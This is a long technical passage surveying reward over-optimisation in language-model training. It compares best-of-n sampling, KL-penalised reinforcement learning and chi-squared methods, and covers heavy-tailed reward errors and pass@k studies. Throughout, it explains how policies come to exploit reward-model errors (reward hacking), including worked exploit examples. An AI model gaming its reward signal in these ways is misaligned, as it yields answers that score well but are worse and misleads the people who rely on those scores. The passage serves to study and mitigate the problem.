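Under best-of-n, true reward peaks at around 250 samples and then falls, while proxy reward keeps rising. Tilting does much worse in this example. No value of β gets the average true reward above about 0.18. At β = 1, tilting is 4.8 nats from the reference policy, about as far as best-of-256 at 4.5 nats, but its true reward is −2.65, compared with 1.25 for best-of-256.

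The difference comes from the size of the exploit's score. If the score were 5 instead of 10, best-of-1,000 would still return the exploit about 9.5% of the time, because the exploit would still rank first, but tilting at β = 1 would return it only 0.9% of the time.

Without a KL penalty, the optimum of policy-gradient training is the exploit. Training cannot move towards the exploit until the policy samples it, but a run that draws 100,000 answers will almost certainly include it. If one exploit appears in a GRPO group of 64, its advantage is about +6. The best ordinary answer's advantage drops from about +2.3 to +1.4, because the exploit raises both the mean and the standard deviation. The update makes the exploit more likely, so it appears more often in later batches.

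### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

One purpose of the KL penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail at this even when the KL divergence is close to zero. Whether it fails depends on how quickly very high scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, as it does for many financial returns. Normal distributions are light-tailed.

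Their proof constructs a policy that writes extreme answers very occasionally. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of answers scoring above t to c/t. Each of these answers scores at least t, so the average proxy reward rises by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t) / P(score above t))

where P is the probability under the reference policy. With normally distributed scores, the logarithm grows like t²/2, so the cost rises as the threshold does. With an exponential tail, the cost stays near c. With a heavy tail, it shrinks towards zero. For example, suppose the reference policy's scores exceed t with probability 1/t³. With c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the new policy writes an extreme answer once in 100,000 tries, gains at least 10 points of average proxy reward, and is only 0.0003 nats from the reference policy.

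The policy's other answers have almost the same distribution as before, so average quality hardly changes unless true quality is itself heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of unlimited proxy reward and no gain in quality catastrophic Goodhart. The formula for exponential tilting also fails when the upper tail is heavy, because the normalising sum Z is infinite for every β. KL-penalised training therefore has no optimum, however strong the penalty.

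Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such errors and no upper limit on true quality, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β shrinks to zero.

They also analyse a policy that returns only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, which resembles best-of-n with a very large n. If error is independent of true quality and has a much heavier tail, a very high proxy reward is usually due to error. Raising the threshold then eventually selects for error alone, and average true quality falls back to that of the reference policy. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential, true quality keeps rising. Independent errors cannot push quality below that of the reference policy, because that requires overrated answers to also tend to be bad, as with the exploit above.

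The theorem about the KL penalty shows that bad policies exist near the reference policy, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow during training. They are less optimistic about a cap on KL. A policy can raise its proxy reward by writing better answers, exploiting errors more often or exploiting more severe errors. They argue that under a fixed KL cap, a policy with a high proxy reward gains most by making its exploits more severe and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

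A reward with an upper limit rules out the catastrophic case. The log-quantile reward, which makes KL-penalised reinforcement learning reproduce best-of-n, has an upper limit of zero. Clipping a reward also sets a limit, but it removes real differences when large values are genuine. For example, a trading agent whose reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss has no reason to avoid ruinous bets.

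### The tails of two reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

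Random sampling rarely reaches extreme rewards, so they also used a gradient-guided search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base model and raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03 points. Catastrophic Goodhart requires the opposite, a very large gain in proxy reward for little KL divergence. However, their search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a stronger search might find a worse case.

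Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent, and that the features a policy exploits to raise its score also make its answers worse. They also suggest that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

The independence assumption is also difficult to relax. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. Mediocre answers with large positive errors then score higher than the best answers, which are scored correctly.

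### Coverage, and why best-of-n degrades

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask how good an answer a developer can guarantee by sampling from a reference policy and scoring the samples with an imperfect reward model. They treat the reward model as given, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the amount of preference data used to train the reward model also limits the achievable gain.

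The measure of success is regret, the average true reward of a target policy minus that of the method's answers. The target can be any policy the developer wants to match. The reward model's error, ε², is the mean squared difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's answers.

The third quantity is coverage, which describes how well the reference policy already represents the target's answers:

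C = average of π_target(y) / π_ref(y), over the target policy's answers

A low C means good coverage. Suppose the reference policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the target policy gives only those correct answers, in the same relative proportions. Each correct answer is then ten times as likely under the target policy, so C is 10.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below about √(C × ε²), and then ask how close best-of-n comes to this limit. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound its regret by

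C/n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second term rises because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely. If the reward model's errors are concentrated on the answers that best-of-n favours, the mean squared error over the returned answers can reach n · ε², and the average error can reach √n · ε.

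With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at n = 100. The first term reaches 1 at n = 10 and the second reaches 1 at n = 10,000, so the guarantee is worthless at either value. Even the best n leaves a regret on the order of 0.1, while the limit for any method is on the order of 0.03.

Huang and colleagues show that the gap is not just a weakness of the proof by constructing cases in which best-of-n's regret does grow as √(n × ε²), because the reward model's errors are on rare outputs that best-of-n finds when n is large. They also show that for every n there is a case with good coverage in which the regret is on the order of ε^(2/3), well above ε when ε is small. They attribute this to best-of-n having only one setting, n. Raising n helps it find better answers, but also removes the only restraint on exploiting the reward model's errors.

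Best-of-n does reach the limit, up to a logarithmic factor, under a stricter kind of coverage that uses the largest ratio between the target and reference policies instead of the average. The largest ratio can be far higher than the average. If the target policy gives 0.1% probability to an answer that the reference policy produces once in a million tries, the ratio for that answer is 1,000, but it adds only one to the average. In the example with right and wrong answers, the ratio is ten for every correct answer, so the two measures agree and a well-chosen n is enough.

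### A penalty that limits the damage from errors

Huang and colleagues' alternative replaces the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 when C is computed for the policy itself. Any policy's average reward-model error is at most √(C × ε²), so penalising C limits the damage the errors can do.

KL divergence does not provide this protection because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, which stays small even when the ratio is enormous. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that wrote extreme answers once in 100,000 tries had a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a C of about 100 million.

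The policy that best balances proxy reward against this penalty has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, (r(y) − λ) / β)

where λ is a cutoff that makes the probabilities add up to one. Answers scoring below λ disappear, and the multiplier for the others rises in a straight line with the score instead of exponentially. In the rare-exploit example, the best β gives an average true reward of about 0.97 and returns the exploit about 3% of the time. That is much better than exponential tilting can do there (0.18), but not as good as best-of-256 (1.25).

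Sampling from this policy requires no training. The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws n answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then goes through the answers, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first one it accepts. The number of draws it needs grows with 1/β, whereas the same procedure for exponential tilting would need exponentially many in 1/β.

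With a suitable β, the method reaches the theoretical limit, and drawing more answers cannot lower its performance below the guaranteed level. However, the ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers usually do not know.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition-style mathematics (MATH) and multiple-choice questions in college mathematics and chemistry. The policies were small open models from 2023 and 2024. Learned reward models selected the answers, but the measure of true quality was whether the final answer was correct. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest and gives the relative change in accuracy for one policy, Mistral 7B, with up to 8,192 samples per question.

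| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-8,192 | GSM8K, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-8,192 | MATH, chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12% | +4% | −20% | +10% |
| Gemma-RM | +22% | +25% | +47% | +46% |
| Llama-RM | +58% | +57% | +133% | +130% |
| ArmoRM | +64% | +53% | +102% | +91% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 was worse than a single sample, and the chi-squared method prevented the loss. With stronger reward models, the chi-squared method brought little or no benefit, and with ArmoRM, the strongest on GSM8K, it did worse than best-of-n. On one GSM8K question that the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM gave its top scores only to correct answers, so a larger n could not hurt and the chi-squared method's caution only made results worse.

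The comparison also favours the chi-squared method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best β but fixed best-of-n's n at 8,192. When they chose n well, best-of-n performed about as well. They expected this, because the two kinds of coverage agree when answers are simply right or wrong. They also tested open-ended instructions, with a language model judging the answers. That test could have shown more about other cases, but with 128 questions and five repetitions it was too noisy to separate the methods.

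### The same question judged by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-n. Their theorems do not contradict those in the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, because the two papers start from different assumptions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | True win rate against the reference policy |
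| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error of its scores | How often it misjudges which of two answers is better |
| Tuned best-of-n | Can fall short of the limit | Reaches the limit, up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-n with very large n | Reward hacking | Reward hacking |

Sriraman and Block argue that their measures suit reward models better than squared error does, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n returns. They also question whether a true numerical reward exists.

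Whether more optimisation lowers true quality depends most on how quality is measured. Huang and colleagues' unfavourable cases depend on outputs that are rare under the reference policy but have a large effect on average reward. A rare output has little effect on a win rate, because a losing answer counts as one loss however bad it is. Suppose the exploit in the earlier example had a true reward of −500 instead of −5. Best-of-64 returns the exploit 0.6% of the time, so the average true reward of best-of-64 would fall from 1.13 to about −2, but its true win rate against the reference policy would stay at about 90%.

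Average reward is therefore the better measure when a single bad output can do great harm, and win rate is better when users only compare answers. When answers are either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent.

In Sriraman and Block's analysis, regret in win rate is at most about

n × (pairwise error) + (shortfall at n)

leaving out constants and logarithms. The pairwise error is the share of answer pairs on which the reward model and the true reward disagree. The shortfall is the part of the target policy's probability that exceeds n times the reference policy's, which n draws cannot reproduce. They prove that no other method of sampling and scoring can guarantee a substantially better balance of the two terms. The first term still grows with n, so the result supports best-of-n only with a well-chosen n.

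Their remedy for a badly chosen n is to draw N answers and return a random one from the top N/M, where M is a fixed number. Drawing more answers then makes the estimate of the top group more precise without making the selection stricter. With M = 200, this rule returns the exploit in the earlier example about 2% of the time, whether it draws 1,000 answers or a million. With a million answers, best-of-n would return it almost every time. The rule is simpler than the chi-squared method, which can be worse by any factor when measured by win rate. But the developer still has to choose M, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain dominant where protection against a large n isn't needed.

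The guarantees weaken when the opponent is another model, as in benchmarks that compare answers with those of a strong commercial system. The error term then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio between the opponent's probability for an answer and the reference policy's probability for the same answer. L could be enormous when the two models differ and the answers are long.

Both analyses also assume that the errors fall where they do the most harm. If a reward model misjudges 10% of pairs, the first term of the win-rate bound reaches 1 at n = 10, and beyond that the bound guarantees nothing. Real disagreement rates can be higher, such as 37% for Llama 2's helpfulness reward model, but best-of-n can still work well if the mistakes are not concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

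## What training can reach that sampling cannot

One argument for selection is that it is safer because it only returns answers that the reference policy already produces. Several alignment researchers debated this argument in the comments on an Alignment Forum post by Buck (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. The post held that RLHF seemed no worse than prompting or filtering as a way to make a model helpful.

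### The case for filtering, and the replies

A commenter called davidad disagreed. People tend to approve of answers that look well reasoned, even when the answers are made up. In ordinary text, answers that look well reasoned are somewhat more likely to be right, and a language model learns this correlation from its training data. Filtering keeps the correlation, so an answer chosen because it looks convincing is also more likely to be right. Davidad argued that reinforcement learning can teach the model to produce answers that look convincing without being right, a failure the commenters called causal Goodhart.

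Buck replied that KL-penalised reinforcement learning aims for exponential tilting, which also only reweights the reference policy's answers. Buck saw no general reason for reinforcement learning to cause more of these failures than best-of-n. Buck cited Gao and colleagues, who found a similar relationship between proxy and gold reward under both methods.

Another commenter, LawrenceC, pointed out that sampling can reach any answer in principle, because a language model gives every possible token some probability. This isn't true if developers cut off the least likely tokens, as they often do. In practice, reinforcement learning regularly finds outputs 30 or more nats from the base model, and best-of-n would need about e³⁰, or 10¹³, samples to match that. At a million answers per second, this would take four months for one prompt.

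LawrenceC added that best-of-10¹³ is "not clearly safe either". An exploit that the reference policy produces once in a trillion tries would almost certainly be among the samples. Erik Jenner suspected that filtering seems safer only because nobody filters hard enough to get ratings as high as a fine-tuned model's.

Training covers such distances in small steps, each starting from a policy that the previous steps have changed. Repeated selection compounds in the same way. If each round imitated perfectly, 44 rounds of the best-of-2 imitation that Sessa and colleagues describe would be equivalent to best-of-10¹³. The argument that selection stays within reach of the reference policy therefore applies to best-of-n and to one round of filtered fine-tuning, but not to many rounds.

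### Keeping or breaking a correlation

Jenner gave a toy example in which the proxy reward and the true value are positively correlated normal variables. Suppose both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Among 1,000 answers, the highest proxy reward averages about 3.24. The true value of that answer averages half as much, 1.62, because the correlation is 0.5.

Training could instead shift the whole distribution, so that a typical answer scores 3.24. Its effect on true value depends on which means it shifts. If training raises the proxy mean by s and the true mean by t, and leaves the spread and the correlation ρ unchanged, the KL divergence from the original distribution is

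KL = s²/2 + (t − ρs)² / (2(1 − ρ²))

The first term is the amount needed to reach the higher proxy reward. The second is the additional amount needed to move true value by more or less than the correlation predicts.

| Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| 3.24 | 0 | 7.00 |
| 3.24 | 3.24 | 7.00 |
| 3.24 | −1.62 | 12.25 |

A KL penalty favours the first row, which has the same gains as best-of-1,000 and is also what exponential tilting gives here. Raising only the proxy reward requires 1.75 nats more divergence. The penalty favours the existing correlation between proxy reward and true value, even when a better one is possible. The third row has twice the true value of the first, but it receives the same penalty as the row with no gain in true value. The preference can also be weak. With β at 0.01, as for Meta's smaller Llama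 2 models, an extra 1.75 nats reduces the penalised reward by less than 0.02 points.

The penalty also can't lead to the distribution in the first row if the network can't produce it. Sam Marks described a model that mixes three internal skills: producing content that is both true and persuasive, content that is only true, and content that is only persuasive. Training for persuasiveness can only change the share of each skill, and the shares must sum to one.

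Suppose the average strengths of the skills are 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model starts by giving each skill an equal share. Its outputs then average 1 for persuasiveness and 0.67 for truth. The best of about 36 samples reaches a persuasiveness of 2, and its truth score rises to 1.17. Training reaches the same persuasiveness by giving the persuasive skill the entire share, which lowers truth to zero.

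Paul Christiano replied that, under a KL penalty, the two methods can differ in this way only because of such limits on what the model can do. Marks also doubted that the example explains the over-optimisation seen in practice, since best-of-n also over-optimises and the example does not account for that.

### Training without a KL penalty

Christiano wrote that without the penalty, the comparison depends on the details of gradient descent. In the Gaussian example, if the two means are separate parameters, the gradient of the average proxy reward points only along the proxy mean, so training doesn't increase the true value. Suppose instead that the network first produces the true value and then computes the proxy reward as half the true value plus noise, with one parameter for the mean of the true value and another for the mean of the noise. The network can produce the same distributions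 as before, but gradient ascent to an average proxy reward of 3.24 now raises the average true value by 1.30.

In some settings, training stays close to the reference policy without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used GRPO with no such penalty to train a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. The reward was a check for success rather than a learned reward model. The model became about as accurate on the new tasks as it did with supervised training on answers from outside the model, and it kept much more of its earlier ability.

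On the science questions, they also tried training only on the model's own correct answers, drawing fresh samples throughout. This is filtered fine-tuning in very short rounds. It behaved much like GRPO and stayed closer to the starting model than the methods that used outside data. They conclude that learning from its own samples keeps the model close to where it started, and that lowering the probability of wrong answers is not essential. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) likewise attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples, not to the KL penalty.

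Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, when answers are simply right or wrong, policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point, the reference policy. If the network can represent the reference policy with all the wrong answers removed, training converges to that policy, which perfect filtering would also produce. The proof requires a convex set of policies, meaning that any mixture of two allowed policies is also allowed.

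This doesn't extend to a learned reward model with graded scores. In the Gaussian example, the proxy reward has no maximum, so there is no optimal policy to converge to. Even when an optimal policy exists, the nearest policy that maximises a faulty reward still exploits the fault. A KL penalty therefore favours the benign shift in Jenner's example, but unpenalised training on a learned reward is not guaranteed to favour it.

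### How far training reached on a drawing task

In *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how far training can go beyond sampling on a task that the starting model did badly. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write code that draws a picture matching a caption. The reward was the similarity between caption and picture, as scored by SigLIP, a learned vision model. SigLIP was not trained on human comparisons, but its scores are graded and can be wrong, like those of a learned reward model.

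Chen and colleagues sampled N drawings per caption from the model at several points in training and compared the best SigLIP score from each set. Later versions scored higher than the step-30 version, but the lead shrank as N grew. They extended the curves in a straight line and estimated that the step-30 version would catch up at between 10⁶ and 10⁸ drawings per caption. They concluded that a developer would need about a million drawings per caption to match what training achieved.

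The curves don't quite show that, because both versions get N samples. The earlier version could need far fewer samples to match a single one from the trained version. Suppose the earlier version's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the trained version's scores average 2.5 points higher with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best of about 100 samples from the earlier version would then match a typical sample from the trained one, but the two best-of-N curves would not meet until N reached about two million. The earlier version had also already had 30 steps of training.

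SigLIP supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the curves measure only proxy reward. Other measures suggest that the drawings did improve. On a benchmark of colours, positions and counts, the average score given by a judge model rose from 8.8 out of 100 before training to 60.8 after it. The policy also picked up the reward model's biases. It used muted colours when trained with SigLIP and mostly plain red and blue when trained with CLIP, another vision model.

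### Much smaller numbers in mathematics

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using a verifier in place of a learned reward model. They measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. Models trained with reinforcement learning were ahead at one attempt, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

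They argue that training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23.

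A weak KL penalty did not prevent the loss. It left accuracy at one attempt about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. The penalty does little to protect rare correct answers, because dropping an answer that had a 1% probability adds only 0.01 nats to the KL divergence.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among the k attempts. If a learned reward model chooses the answer instead, the base model would need more samples to match the trained model, and might never do so.

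### Replies to Yue and colleagues

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether such crossovers are statistically sound. Of nine public models evaluated with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, only one met Yang's criterion, and that one narrowly. None met it after a correction for multiple tests. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models.

The token limit alone could change the result. One model, DeepScaleR, showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, an unconvincing one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their attempts.

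Yang then used a limit of 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base model, by about two percentage points at 128 attempts. Two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a small model with GRPO in four ways and tested it on 3,000 problems. All four versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, but only by 10 to 17 of the 3,000 problems.

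| Comparison | Score | Samples at which the less-trained model catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, drawing code | Learned vision model | 10⁶ to 10⁸, extrapolated |
| Yue and colleagues, mathematics | Verifier | Tens to hundreds |
| Yang, two 1.5-billion-parameter models | Verifier | Between 11 and 63 |
| Yang, two 7-billion-parameter models | Verifier | No clear crossover up to 128 |
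| Yang, four GRPO runs | Verifier | 178 to 234 |

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports the same tendency on counting problems, also with a verifier. GRPO greatly improved single-attempt accuracy, but with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 98.0% of problems and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%, a gap within the margin of error.

The losses seem to come from a small group of problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that training pushes some problems towards certain success and others towards failure. Yang found two AIME problems that the base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. In Yang's two clear crossovers, about 3% of problems went from occasionally solved to never solved, usually because the model had settled on one wrong answer. Removing these problems eliminated the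 crossovers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains that training can commit the policy to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) treats training as exponential tilting over solution strategies that many problems share. Suppose 60% of problems can be solved only with algebra and 40% only with a diagram, and a model uses each strategy half the time. It solves 50% of problems in one attempt and 99.9% in ten. If training makes it use algebra 90% of the time, it solves 58% in one attempt but only 86% in ten. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in single-attempt accuracy makes some problem harder for the model to solve. If one strategy worked at least as well as the others on every problem, training could improve accuracy without this loss.

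Other replies argue that training does more than sharpen existing ability. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct, and concludes that training promotes correct reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

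*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but losses elsewhere increasingly offset these gains as training continued. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the base model couldn't solve a problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

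### Why the two tasks might differ so much

One likely reason is that the base models in the mathematics experiments could already solve many of the problems occasionally, whereas the untrained Qwen model could hardly draw. A drawing also has many parts that must all be right. If it has ten parts and the model gets each right 25% of the time, about one drawing in a million is entirely right. If training raises the rate for each part to 80%, about one in nine is.

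How long the trained model keeps its lead also depends on the kind of score. A verifier gives every correct answer the same score, so the lead on a problem disappears once both models solve it. A graded similarity score can keep rising as a drawing improves, so the trained model can stay ahead for longer.

Part of the gap may also come from the extrapolation. Yang fitted curves to data from 256 attempts and predicted the results at 4,096, only 16 times as many. For two of the five trained models, the best prediction was wrong about whether the model would be ahead of or behind the base model. The estimate of 10⁶ to 10⁸ is therefore much less certain than the crossovers that Yue and Yang observed directly.

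### The same limit on exploits and on gains

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely. If an exploit appears once in a billion samples, best-of-64 returns it at most about once in 16 million runs. The same limit applies to an equally rare brilliant answer. Training could make either one common, depending on which the reward model scores higher.

Selection gives much less protection against exploits that the reference policy already writes fairly often, because even a small batch may include one.

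At practical values of n, selection is safer than training against rare exploits because it optimises less. Optimising less may sacrifice little improvement if the reference policy can already do the task occasionally, as in much of the mathematics that Yue and colleagues tested, and the reward model can recognise a correct answer. But when the reference policy can hardly do the task at all, as with the drawings, a small n gives up much of the improvement that training could bring.

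## Experiments with a simulated human judge

The theory shows that true quality can fall as optimisation continues, but the point at which it starts to fall depends on the errors of the particular reward model. Collecting enough human judgments of quality to find that point by experiment would be too expensive, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a second reward model as the judge.

### A large reward model in place of people

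The simulated judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human comparisons for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The judge's score is called the gold reward. The researchers used a policy to generate pairs of answers and labelled the answer with the higher gold reward in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, set aside 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

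They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one proxy at a time, using either PPO or best-of-n for n up to 60,000, and recorded the gold reward throughout. The KL penalty was zero except in one experiment. They shifted all scores so that the reference policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a standard deviation of one.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows what best-of-n returned with a small proxy of 12 million parameters.

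| n | Answer returned | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-100 selected a wrong one with a much higher proxy reward. The gold reward moves erratically on a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve. In the last row, the judge scored the pothole above the sponge, which shows a weakness of the method.

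### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold reward against d = √KL. They used the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Two formulas fitted the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

A larger α means a steeper initial rise, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper fall. The researchers fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so the α values in the two formulas are not comparable.

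The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). The gold reward returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold reward is βd. It returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

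The next table uses invented coefficients for illustration, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n and α = 0.5 and β = 0.16 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Best-of-n needs about | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 samples | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 150 samples | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 samples | 1.25 (peak) | 0.88 |
| 9 | 22,000 samples | 1.20 | 0.97 |
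| 70 | Out of reach | – | 1.34 (peak) |
| 400 | Out of reach | – | 0.41 |

The best-of-n curve is fairly flat near its peak. Going from 1,400 samples to 22,000 takes 16 times as much compute and lowers the gold reward by only 0.05.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula by trying several on curves they already had. It can't be right near d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite because −log d grows without limit. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes this problem, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

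Neither formula is derived from theory or fits the proxy reward well. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to √KL under both methods, but a linear fit in √KL was too crude to predict it.

### Comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach a given gold reward and to over-optimise. In the illustration, best-of-n reaches a gold reward of 1.25 at 6.25 nats, and reinforcement learning does so at about 30.

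The KL divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. Without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, but not all of that increase affects the reward. Suppose an answer has 50 places where two words would do equally well, and the reference policy picks each word half the time. If the trained policy happens to settle on one word in each place, the KL divergence rises by 50 × log 2, or about 35 nats, without changing the answer's quality or score. A tiny KL divergence can also come with a large change in reward, as can happen when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

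Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods, although it works well within each one. This matters to a developer setting a KL limit. In the illustration, a limit of 6 nats is right for best-of-n but would stop reinforcement learning at about two-thirds of its peak gold reward.

When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning initially needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. A PPO policy's large KL divergence is therefore not in itself evidence that the policy is more over-optimised. However, they mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce different trends.

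An earlier experiment with human judges had a similar main result. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that, at the same average proxy reward, people found summaries from PPO and best-of-n about equally good, even though the PPO policy was further from the starting model in KL divergence.

### What the KL penalty did

In a separate experiment, Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, the penalised and unpenalised policies had the same gold reward. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower KL divergence, so its effect on gold reward was like that of stopping training early.

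The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as the theory of exponential tilting predicts. But it did not raise the gold reward, so the penalised policies had a larger gap between the two. The researchers saw signs that this result depends heavily on the training settings. PPO's clip may also have acted as a mild penalty in all the runs.

If the result holds generally, a developer who can measure true quality during training could get the same benefit without a penalty by stopping when quality peaks. Most developers can't measure it often enough to do this, which is one reason to keep the penalty.

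### Reward model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. For best-of-n, both coefficients, α and β, changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α was almost the same at every size, while β fell as the proxy grew.

With α fixed, the peak is very sensitive to β. In the illustration, lowering β from 0.16 to 0.14 moves the peak from 70 to 171 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.34 to 1.83. A slightly better reward model could therefore allow much more training. Likewise, a small error in the fitted β causes a large error in the predicted peak.

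More preference data also helped, but the coefficients followed no clean formula as the data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training longer on the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. A proxy that gives both options equal probability has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes brought it to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 brought it to 0.655.

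Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward, whereas Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less.

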